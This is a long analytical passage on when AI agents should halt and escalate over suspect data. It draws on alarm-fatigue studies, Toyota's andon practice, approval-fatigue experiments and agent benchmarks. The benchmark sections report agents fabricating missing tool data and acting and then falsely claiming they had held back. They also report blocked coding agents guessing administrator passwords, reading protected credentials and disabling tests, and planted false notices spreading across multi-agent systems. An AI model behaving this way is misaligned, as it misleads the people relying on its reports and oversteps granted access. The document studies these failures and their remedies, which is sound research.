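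If a person is likely to take longer to respond than serious harm takes to occur, the software has to put itself into a safe state when it halts, not just alert someone. The crew of Air France 447 had less than five minutes to respond, and MCAS could act again five seconds after each correction. Cloudflare's engineers needed about three hours to find the cause and restore the old file.

### Rates and the halts that nobody reports

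Incident reports can show how a failure happened but not how often halting helps, because investigators start from a crash or an outage and work backwards. They don't collect cases in which a sensor failed during a flight and nobody was hurt, or a program rejected a bad file and carried on with the old one.

The earlier example of an automatic check on the retailer's data shows how misleading this can be. In 100,000 runs, the check flagged 95 of the 100 bad ones and 1,998 sound ones. Suppose the ordering agent halts on every flag and the retailer writes an incident report only when a bad order goes through. The file will contain five reports, all about failures. A manager who read it would conclude that the check was useless, although it had stopped 95% of the bad orders. The file would also omit the 1,998 needless halts, which might be the better reason to change the check.

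The same bias affects judgements about Air France 447. The BEA also examined other flights on which Airbus aircraft of the same family temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings, and those crews kept control. Someone who knew only about the crash might think that disconnecting the autopilot usually ends in disaster.

Figures are missing on how often the 5.5-degree limit in the new 737 MAX software shuts down MCAS unnecessarily. Such a shutdown would normally lead to a warning light, an uneventful landing and a note for the mechanics. Those notes could provide the figures, but accident reports won't, because nobody investigates a flight that ended normally.

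The near-boarding is a rare case of a halt that prevented harm and still became public, though that took months and four people willing to talk to journalists. Successful halts in companies attract much less interest, and the companies have little reason to publish them. The retailer therefore can't use these four cases, three of which are famous because they went badly, to determine whether its agents should halt more or less often than they do now.

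## Studies of false alarms and of production lines that workers can stop

Needless halts rarely lead to an incident report, but researchers have counted needless alarms in hospitals, control rooms and laboratories for decades. Their results matter to the retailer because each false halt costs $50 in the earlier calculation and can also make later halts less useful, including correct ones. The buyer may start to answer more slowly, release orders unread or have an engineer switch the check off.

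### Alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. Each bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or about one every eight minutes.

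Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms with the recorded heart signals and found that 88.8% were false. One patient set off 45.2% of the alarms they reviewed, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate for a typical patient. That patient's heartbeat was faint in most of the monitor's leads but clear in one that the monitor could have used. A retailer might similarly find that one badly connected warehouse causes half of its false halts. Repairing that connection would help more than raising the threshold for every product.

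Even a true alarm may need no response. With one unusual patient excluded, the monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly rhythm, but only 12 lasted long enough to warrant treatment. Another patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off about 30,000 alarms in six days because nobody had adjusted the standard settings. An agent in the purchasing chain would be doing the equivalent if it halted every week over a product whose sales always swing wildly.

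Other counts give very different results. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which only 15.3% of alarms were false, while *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* cites a range of 85% to 99% for false or clinically insignificant alarms. Part of the gap probably comes from whether researchers count accurate alarms that need no action along with false ones.

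According to the same review, alarms directly take up 35% of an intensive care nurse's working time. Their indirect effects are harder to measure, and Drew and colleagues counted alarms rather than nurses' responses to them. However, they cite a patient whose heart stopped after repeated low heart rate alarms that nobody on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, the loss of sensitivity that comes from hearing too many alarms, had contributed to the patient's death.

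Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms, but the benefit to patients is less certain. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviews measures that nurses can take. Programmes that combined several measures were associated with fewer alarms that needed no action and with safer monitoring. This association doesn't prove that the programmes caused the improvement, and safer monitoring doesn't necessarily mean fewer deaths.

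### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when people respond slowly, or not at all, to alarms that have often been false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true.

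Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, answering all of them is right 75% of the time, while answering a random 75% is right only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

Matching would cost the retailer almost all of the check's benefit. The automatic check described earlier raises 2,093 flags in 100,000 runs, and 95 of them are correct. A buyer who matched that 4.5% would look into about 95 flags at random, catch four bad orders and release the other 91. If each mistaken order costs $5,000, the retailer would lose about $483,000, compared with $500,000 with no check and $130,000 if the buyer looked into every flag. This estimate assumes that people still match when only 4.5% of flags are correct, well below the 25% that Bliss and colleagues tested.

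*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which a total of 256 people ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm for faulty products. The least reliable alarms were true only 10% of the time. In the first experiment, people had no way to check an alarm. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

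Ignoring the alarms made sense in that experiment, because a needless response lost as many points as a missed fault, and participants could use the time on another task. For the buyer, one of these errors is much worse than the other. In the second experiment, participants could check the underlying data, and they ignored far fewer alarms. This held even when checking took more effort, although adding a further task affected the result.

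An unreliable aid can also be worse than no aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, drawing partly on work by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon, puts the limit at about 75% reliability, below which people may keep depending on an aid they would do better to ignore. Reliability here is the share of all the aid's judgements that are right, including decisions to stay silent. By that measure the retailer's check is 98% reliable, even though only 4.5% of its flags are correct, so the 75% limit is little help when faults are rare.

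The limit may also depend on the type of error. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, the only errors were in timing, and warnings with 80% reliability helped people find road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner. In a second experiment, the errors included false alarms, and the warnings gave no benefit at any reliability tested. The experiments also differed in how often hazards appeared, so false alarms may not explain the whole difference.

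### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined whether frequent false alarms led working air traffic controllers to disregard true ones, known as the cry-wolf effect. They analysed 495 alerts warning that two aircraft were getting too close, and 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that got no response, but the researchers found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

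The most likely explanation is that controllers can see the aircraft on radar. They don't have to guess whether an alert is true, so they can ignore the false ones and still act on the rest. Manzey and colleagues' second experiment supports this, as does the air traffic study's other finding that controllers were less likely to comply with an alert when the conflict was harder to visualise.

The controllers also had better alarms than the nurses in San Francisco, since more than half of the controllers' alerts were true. The controllers were trained professionals who knew that a missed alert could kill people, while the students in the laboratory stood to lose a few points. The study supports sending the evidence with each halt, but because of these differences it can't show that access to the data would be enough to keep a buyer attentive when 95% of halts are false.

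### Toyota's andon cord

Toyota asks its assembly workers to report problems often, which would seem likely to cause alarm fatigue. The Lean Enterprise Institute describes a typical andon (Japanese for "lamp") as an overhead signboard with a number for each workstation. The number lights up when a machine detects a problem or a worker pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help.

When a worker pulls the cord, the line keeps moving until it reaches a fixed position at the end of the current work cycle, according to Lean Blog (2026), which cites Liker and Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*. That gives the team leader perhaps 5 to 30 seconds to solve the problem, and if they succeed, the line doesn't stop. According to a Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), stopping at a fixed position keeps the workstations synchronized.

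Reports differ on how often workers pull the cord. Lean Blog (2007) gives 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. Gemba Academy, citing the same plant's virtual tour, gives 5,000 a day at a time when the plant was building 2,000 vehicles a day. Both count pulls, and most pulls don't stop the line, so neither figure shows how often production halted.

Toyota can handle so many calls partly because it keeps someone free to answer them. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* (2026) explains that a team leader is not supposed to spend every second making parts. When nobody needs help, the leader investigates what caused earlier calls and tries to keep it from happening again. Toyota therefore pays much of the direct cost of calls in advance, as wages for team leaders with time to spare.

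Having staff ready to respond may not be enough to get workers to pull the cord. At Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, workers pulled it only twice a week, although Ford had consulted former Toyota employees and created a team leader role similar to Toyota's. Lean Blog attributes the low number to a history of mistrust between workers and managers rather than to fewer defects. These accounts come from enthusiasts for Toyota's methods and lack a controlled comparison, but they are a good reason not to treat a low number of halts as proof of clean data.

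The retailer could copy the fixed position by letting the ordering agent continue its checks and paperwork after it raises a doubt, and stop only when the order has to go out. It would also need to set aside time for the buyer to review flags. If the chain handles 5,000 orders a day, the automatic check raises about 105 flags, which take three and a half hours at two minutes each. A buyer who already has a full day's work can't do that properly. The buyer will also find it harder to answer within seconds than a team leader does, because the buyer can't walk over and look at the stock.

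### People who approve AI agents' requests

Many AI agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

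Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain only part of the low refusal rate, because about five in six testers missed the command even when they had seen few requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic check that replaces most approval requests.

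Other users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies automatic approval as a contributing factor in 80 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. But people who stop approving each step may still supervise in other ways. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

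Fatigue may also build up over months of real work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from their first reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall. But the agents may have started to write better code, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

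Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. If the retailer trained its ordering agent on the buyer's past approvals, the agent would learn those habits along with the buyer's real preferences.

Asking people for approval less often does not fully solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven. When a model handled the routine actions and asked about only ten, people approved 46%. A third group wrote their own rules in advance and saw about 11 requests each, but approved 67% of the excessive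 actions they were asked about. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes, too short to show what fewer requests would do over several weeks.

Better evidence seems to help more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one violation, the agent asked to send an approved auditor a file it had built from raw invoices, although the user had allowed only totals. Each volunteer saw one of four displays.

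| What the volunteer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the evidence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

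Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, although half of all requests were harmful and they had good reason to be alert. A buyer who sees one bad order in every 22 halts would probably miss a larger share.

### How many halts a buyer can answer

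A halt over suspect data differs from a permission request in ways that could help the buyer. It comes with a reason, and it should be much rarer because the agent asks only when something looks wrong. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may read less routine questions more carefully, though plans may also contain more to object to. None of the experiments on approving agents' requests tested halts over suspect data, so the size of any advantage is unknown.

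The cry-wolf effect should still carry over, because it comes from people's experience of false alarms, whatever raises them. The retailer can include it in the cost calculation by estimating how many halts the buyer reads. If the buyer reads half of the flags and releases the rest at no cost, the loss over 100,000 runs rises from about $130,000 to $315,000. A stricter setting might catch only 80 of the 100 bad orders but raise just 500 false flags. If the buyer then reads every flag, the loss is about $129,000. The stricter setting misses 15 more bad orders than the original does when the buyer reads everything, but its loss is less than half of what the original loses when the buyer reads only half of the flags.

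*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires with each request. In the model, sending the reviewer more actions can make the system less safe, and the system is safest when only some actions are sent. The result depends on how quickly the reviewer tires, which is assumed, not measured in people. The retailer could measure it by occasionally adding a known bad order to the halts sent to the buyer, with a safeguard to keep it from reaching a supplier, and recording whether the buyer catches it.

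## Experiments that plant faults in an agent's inputs or environment

Researchers can test an AI agent by giving it an ordinary task, corrupting something it reads or uses, and recording every step it takes. The agent can fail by overlooking the fault or by noticing it and carrying on. An agent that overlooks faults needs better evidence, but more evidence may not help one that notices them and carries on anyway.

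### Whether agents notice a fault

In ToolMaze, a set of tests published in June 2026, Zhu and colleagues classify each fault as explicit or implicit and as transient or permanent. The table shows the right response to each combination.

| | Transient: only the first call fails | Permanent: every call fails |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | The tool reports that it is temporarily unavailable. The agent should retry. | The tool reports that its owner has removed it. The agent should use another tool or stop. |
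| Implicit | The tool returns a wrong result once. The agent should notice and retry. | The tool returns a wrong result every time. The agent should notice, then use another tool or stop. |

The researchers built 270 simulated tools, such as a weather lookup and a flight booking, and had language models combine them into 400 tasks. Each task has five versions, one without a fault and one for each of four kinds of fault, for 2,000 in all. They fixed each faulty reply in advance, so every model receives the same one.

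A language model wrote the implicit faults and was instructed to make each error obvious without outside information. For example, a price might be −$50, or a reply might report ten items but list none. The tenfold fall in the purchasing chain is harder to catch because it could be real.

Agents still missed most of these errors. With no planted fault, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks, the best result of the nine models. With an implicit fault, its success rate fell to about 6%, whether the fault was transient or permanent. With an explicit fault, it succeeded in 49% of the transient cases and 27% of the permanent ones.

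An agent may handle a fault well and still fail the task because of a later mistake, so Zhu and colleagues also measured how often agents recovered from the faults they met, counting a justified stop as a recovery. Averaged over all models, the recovery rate was 37 points lower for implicit faults than for explicit ones. The gap was 54 points for transient faults but only 21 for permanent ones, mainly because agents also did badly with explicit permanent faults.

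Those recovery rates come from runs in which the agents were warned that tools might fail, asked to check whether each result made sense, and told to stop and report if a step became impossible. These instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate with implicit faults from 6% to between 25% and 28%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved more, from 7% to 43% with transient faults and from 9% to 34% with permanent ones. Both models still did far worse than on tasks without a fault.

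Larger models were only slightly better at recovering from faults. Among the six models whose developers publish their size, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an 18-point rise in success on fault-free tasks and a 5-point rise in recovery. Six models from several developers are weak evidence of a trend, but a retailer shouldn't expect a bigger model to solve the problem.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) also found that whether agents detected a fault depended heavily on whether the tool reported an error. Its 1,920 trials used a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter and a value that was wrong but had the usual form. Models trained to reason at length took more actions than otherwise similar models, but they noticed faults less often and recovered no more often.

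Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that reasoning did help. When they removed the written reasoning that agents produce before acting, confident fabrication, meaning a wrong answer stated as fact, rose by 8.3 percentage points. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because thinking before a step may help any given model even if the training that produces long reasoning also makes models more likely to press on.

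Kaynar and colleagues tested four agents in 2,100 runs with planted faults, and the agents fabricated information in 6% to 26% of runs. The kind of fault mattered more than the model. Agents tended to report failure honestly when a tool refused a request outright, but when it returned only part of the data, they made up the rest in up to 38% of runs. A stock update that stops after one warehouse in ten is an example of such a partial result. A monitor that compared the agents' work with the tools' output and flagged what to correct reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%.

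A failure rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what evidence of the fault the agent had. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same planted fault and the same bad outcome, even though the agent read data contradicting the fault in one run and never received such data in the other. ToolMaze largely avoids this problem because the faulty reply itself contains the contradiction. The ordering agent sees only the order, so it may have no evidence of a fault.

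### Tasks in which the agent has to halt

A hundred of the ToolMaze tasks are linear. The agent has to use five to seven tools in a fixed order, and no tool has a substitute. If a tool fails permanently, the only correct response is to halt before the next step and report the problem. The table shows how often four of the models did so.

| Model | Explicit fault, no warning | Explicit fault, with warning | Implicit fault, no warning | Implicit fault, with warning |
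|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 21% | 3% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 60% | 5% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5% | 39% | 0% | 6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 3% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The results for explicit faults are more surprising. An agent that reads that a tool no longer exists has little left to detect, yet without a warning these models halted properly in fewer than one run in ten. Some agents also carried on after noticing an implicit fault. In one published example, a date-conversion tool kept returning corrupted data, and the agent recognised the corruption but went on to the next tool.

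This is partly because the standard instructions told agents to complete every part of the task and never mentioned stopping. The warning both made agents more suspicious and allowed them to stop. Extra suspicion should hardly matter when a fault is explicit, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's rise from 9% to 60% probably came mostly from the permission to stop.

### A false count, a warning and permission to stop

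A later experiment separated the two effects, using a fault much like the retailer's. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) had agents query a catalogue of 400 records for the number that met two or three conditions. In a typical planted fault, the catalogue ignored one condition and returned a count that was too high. The reply looked normal and carried the usual success code.

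Real services fail in the same way. Dip and colleagues sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name, to 15 public research databases. Eleven of them answered at least one such request with a wrong or incomplete result and no error message. In the worst case, the database returned a count 691 times too large.

Such a reply shows no sign of the fault, so the researchers' software made extra queries to check that the number of records meeting a condition plus the number not meeting it equaled the total. The retailer could ask for the stock in one warehouse, in all the others, and in all of them together. If the figures don't add up, and no goods moved between the queries, at least one figure is wrong.

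The table shows how often agents built on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, gave a wrong count when the catalogue was faulty.

| What the agents received | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check and no special instructions | 74.0% |
| Permission to answer "cannot be determined", but no check | 73.3% |
| A warning that the count had failed the check | 70.1% |
| The warning and the permission | 18.2% |
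| No count, because the software withheld it | 1.7% |

Neither the warning nor the permission did much alone, but together they removed most of the wrong answers. The agents had registered the warning but gave the number anyway. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on sound runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. With both the warning and the permission, the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model, whereas withholding the count kept it below 4% for every model.

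In another version, a language model judged each run using the results of the extra queries. It flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs, but the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the runs it flagged. Ignoring this judge could be sensible in everyday use, because it also flagged 13.9% of the sound runs. If one run in a thousand is bad, a flag raises the probability of bad data to only about 0.6%, which is below the 1% threshold that applies when a halt costs $50 and an error costs $5,000. The same reasoning doesn't justify ignoring a failed arithmetic check, because a sum that doesn't add up proves that something is wrong.

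In most faulty runs, the protected agents reported that they could not determine the count, rather than giving the correct one. With a quarter of all tasks faulty, they answered 67% of the tasks and got 3.3% of those answers wrong, compared with 24.6% for agents without protection. A retailer would benefit from fewer but more accurate answers only if someone could look up the missing counts before the shops ran short of stock.

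### Telling sound tasks from unsound ones

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data. The agent should complete one and should decline or ask a question in the other. It scores only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always declines scores zero. If all the tasks were faulty, an agent could do very well by answering "cannot be determined" every time, though it would be useless on sound tasks.

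For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, a program checks the record of tool calls for the action the agent should have withheld. A language model separately judges whether the agent's final message declines the task or asks for clarification, and the two results must agree. For tasks that only call for a report, the language model's judgment is the only check.

None of the 17 models handled as many as 60% of the pairs correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and the average was 45.7%. On average, agents were right in 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and 59.1% of those they should not have. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better on the second kind of task than on the first.

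Conflicting evidence, the category closest to a doubtful stock count, was the hardest of the eight. In one task, a file's details gave its version as 2024, while the official register gave 2025. Agents handled about 28% of the pairs in this category correctly, and the best model managed 40%. They did best, at 67%, when they lacked a tool that the task required. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each agent attempted each task once, so the differences between models within a category are unreliable.

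In some tasks, the reason to stop appears only after the agent has begun, for example when two records turn out to disagree. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, a tool had already given the agent this information and it proceeded anyway, so more data would not have prevented most of these failures. The figure doesn't separate agents that understood the problem and ignored it from agents that failed to notice it. At least some understood it. GPT-5.4, for instance, repeated a label that marked a document as confidential and embargoed, then reproduced the protected content.

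### Acting first and claiming restraint afterwards

Liu and colleagues also sorted the runs in which an agent should have held back. In 59.9% of them, the agent withheld the action and said so. In 17.8%, it took no wrong action but didn't say it was declining. If an ordering agent did this, the buyer would learn about the missing order only when the goods failed to arrive, so this behavior wouldn't count as a proper halt. In 19.7%, the agent neither held back nor claimed to.

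In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, the agent acted and then claimed it had not. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the runs in which it should have withheld a change. For the retailer, this is the most dangerous outcome, because the buyer would read that the order was on hold while the supplier was loading it for delivery. To catch the error, the retailer would have to compare the agent's message with the record of orders sent.

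Sometimes the agent noticed the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. An ordering agent makes the same mistake if it cancels the standing orders before examining the count. In another task, three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

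Agents were no more careful when a task involved an action that would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5% of these tasks, compared with 61.8% of tasks that called only for a report. An agent that weighed the possible loss would hold back more readily as that loss grew.

### Blocked agents and the point of sufficient evidence

To judge whether an agent stops too late, researchers have to decide when it knew enough to stop. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, did this with ImpasseBench, in which coding agents try to repair faulty software after the researchers have added an obstacle. Eight models attempted 102 repair tasks with twelve kinds of obstacle, in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

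For each lasting obstacle, the researchers listed in advance the observations that would together establish the problem. A program then marked the step at which the agent had collected them all, the point of sufficient evidence. Suppose the agent can't edit a file because the folder belongs to the administrator's account. One refused edit is not enough, since the agent might be able to change the permissions. Once it has also seen who owns the folder, or has tried and failed to change the permissions, it has enough evidence that it needs help. An agent that gives up before this point has stopped too early, and one that keeps trying afterwards is wasting effort or doing something worse.

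In the runs that needed outside help, 98.6% of agents had enough evidence to stop after an average of seven or eight steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third of them used up all 80 steps. Some guessed at the administrator's password, tried to read protected credentials or disabled the tests their repair had to pass. Every unsafe request the researchers detected in these runs came after that point.

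Chen and colleagues then gave the agents an escalation tool, which ends the run and sends a person a ticket describing the obstacle, the evidence and the help needed. They told the agents to use it for lasting problems they could not fix. The share of runs that used up every step fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after the point of sufficient evidence fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Agents could already end a run honestly by marking their work as unverified, so they seem to have needed a clearly approved way to ask for help.

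The tool also caused a few needless handovers. In ten runs, an agent asked for help over a fault that would have cleared after two failed attempts. Nine of those runs used GPT-5.6 Terra.

Another model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, mostly ignored the tool and sent a ticket in only a fifth of the runs that needed one. The researchers added a monitor that checked the tools' output for telling combinations of errors. When it found one, it reminded the agent to consider what work was still possible and offered a partly completed ticket, but left the decision to the agent. On a new set of tasks, the share of blocked runs in which a request for help was accepted rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then removed the obstacle, and the agent eventually repaired 21.8% of blocked tasks, up from 7.6%. Results on tasks without an obstacle hardly changed.

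This reminder worked much better than Dip and colleagues' warning about a false count, which barely changed the agents' answers. The blocked agents had a tool for asking and couldn't finish the job, while the agents with a false count could finish by reporting it.

Many of the handovers were incomplete. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 tickets, some of which it had written, and judged that 74.1% gave a person enough information to act on. It rated its own tickets most highly, although it could not see which model had written each one. Nearly all the tickets identified the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% described the agent's progress only partly. If an ordering agent left the same gap, the buyer would know that the stock count was in doubt but not whether the agent had already cancelled the standing orders.

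ImpasseBench is only partly relevant to suspect data, because its obstacles block the agent's work rather than feed it false information. Blocked agents are refused again each time they try to continue, which helps explain why nearly all of them collected enough evidence. But if an ordering agent has a false stock count, the supplier still accepts the order and the run appears to have succeeded. The 98.6% figure therefore doesn't show how often agents would recognise bad data, and an agent that sees nothing wrong has no reason to use an escalation tool. The experiment is better evidence of what agents do once they know enough. As in Dip and colleagues' experiment, agents stopped far more often when they had evidence and an approved way to stop.

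### How an error spreads from one agent to the next

When an agent in a chain acts on bad data, it passes the error to the next agent. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved in each of six widely used systems for running several agents together. In five of them, every agent ended up repeating or relying on the notice, even in systems where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

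In systems with a central coordinating agent, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it was planted. In LangGraph, one such system, an error planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while an error planted in an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of agents. A retailer with a coordinating agent would therefore gain most by checking the data that this agent sends out.

The spread to every agent probably overstates the danger from ordinary bad data, because the researchers wrote the notice into the first agent's instructions, which it had good reason to trust. They also put false claims in ordinary messages. In LangChain, a system that runs its agents in sequence, a bare false claim reached the final result in at most 3.3% of runs. When the researchers presented the claim as something like company policy, it reached the final result in 85% to 97% of runs. An order for 40,000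 units that arrives from the usual sender in the usual format probably has some of the same authority.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a model called REPA to try to predict how errors spread between agents. They measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input contained an error, then combined the measurements along the route that messages take. In tests with three Qwen models, the predicted ranking of how badly errors affected different set-ups had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that went straight from the original error to the final answer. A retailer could use this approach to find the agent in its chain that most needs a check.

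In the same experiments, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when the error was in the input that all the agents shared, but by only about 2 to 4 points when it reached a single agent. The other agents presumably made up for the error because they still had the correct input. The purchasing chain lacks this protection because the forecasting, ordering and paying agents all depend on one stock count and have no separate source.

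Errors can also shrink along a chain. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had up to three agents in turn rewrite answers to general knowledge questions. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, although factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Agents can use what they learned in training to correct an answer about photosynthesis, for example, but an ordering agent can't correct a retailer's stock count this way because no model has learned that number.

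### Results on newer models

Developers have since replaced many of the models in these experiments. The newest OpenAI model in both ToolMaze and AgentAbstain was GPT-5.5, and the newest Anthropic models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. Several later experiments included GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, and one included Claude Opus 5. Both companies have since released newer models.

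GPT-5.6 did well when something blocked its work. In ImpasseBench, neither of the two versions tested used up its 80 steps on an obstacle that needed outside help, even without the escalation tool. But in Dip and colleagues' experiment, three versions of GPT-5.6 gave a wrong count in 70.2% of faulty runs, hardly better than the older open-weight models. When the software withheld counts that failed the check, the rate fell to 0.5%. Without the check, better judgement would probably not have helped much, because the replies looked normal.

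*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao et al., 2026) tested whether newer models can investigate a case and then refrain from acting. The models first read a description of an action, such as refunding a duplicate charge, and decided whether to allow, block or defer it. Claude Opus 5 answered correctly in 97.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 96.5%. In a separate set of 175 cases, the agents had to gather the facts themselves, and the right outcome was to complete the investigation and take no action. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 63.4% of these and GPT-5.6 Sol in 65.7%, when each ran in its developer's own coding software.

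The failures included agents that stopped before they had finished investigating, as well as agents that acted recklessly. An ordering agent would fail this way if it held an order without checking the delivery log. The large drop suggests that a retailer can't learn much by asking an agent what it would do with a doubtful order. The retailer has to let the agent work through the order in a safe copy of the chain.

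Newer models aren't always better at abstaining. Liu and colleagues compared successive models from the same developers and found that correct abstention rose by 13 percentage points in the Claude family and 22 in the Gemini family. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. A retailer that upgrades its ordering agent would therefore need to retest whether it halts when it should.

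## How well agents judge when to stop, and what changes it

An agent that halts too rarely may be underestimating the chance that its data are bad, or it may estimate that chance correctly but have a halting threshold that is too high for the retailer's costs. These faults need different fixes, but the record of orders looks the same in both cases.

### One set of mistakes, two possible faults

In the earlier case, a halt costs $50, a mistaken order costs $500 and the threshold is 10%. If the ordering agent handles 200 orders, 100 with a 5% chance of bad data and 100 with a 20% chance, it should place the 5% orders and hold the 20% orders.

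| Agent | Its estimates | Its threshold | False halts | Missed halts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5% and 20% | 10% | 80 | 5 | $7,500 |
| Estimates too high | 15% and 60% | 10% | 175 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Threshold too low | 5% and 20% | 3% | 175 | 0 | $10,000 |
| Estimates too low | 2% and 8% | 10% | 0 | 25 | $12,500 |
| Threshold too high | 5% and 20% | 30% | 0 | 25 | $12,500 |

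To find the fault, an engineer has to record the agent's estimates and compare them with what was really in the warehouse. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimates has the same effect as a shifted threshold, so moving the threshold corrects it. For example, an agent that always estimates five points too high should halt at 15% instead of 10%.

If an agent assigns every order the same 8% risk, any threshold will make it hold all 200 orders or none of them. To tell the orders apart, it needs to get better evidence or use its existing evidence better.

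### Eight models and their hidden thresholds

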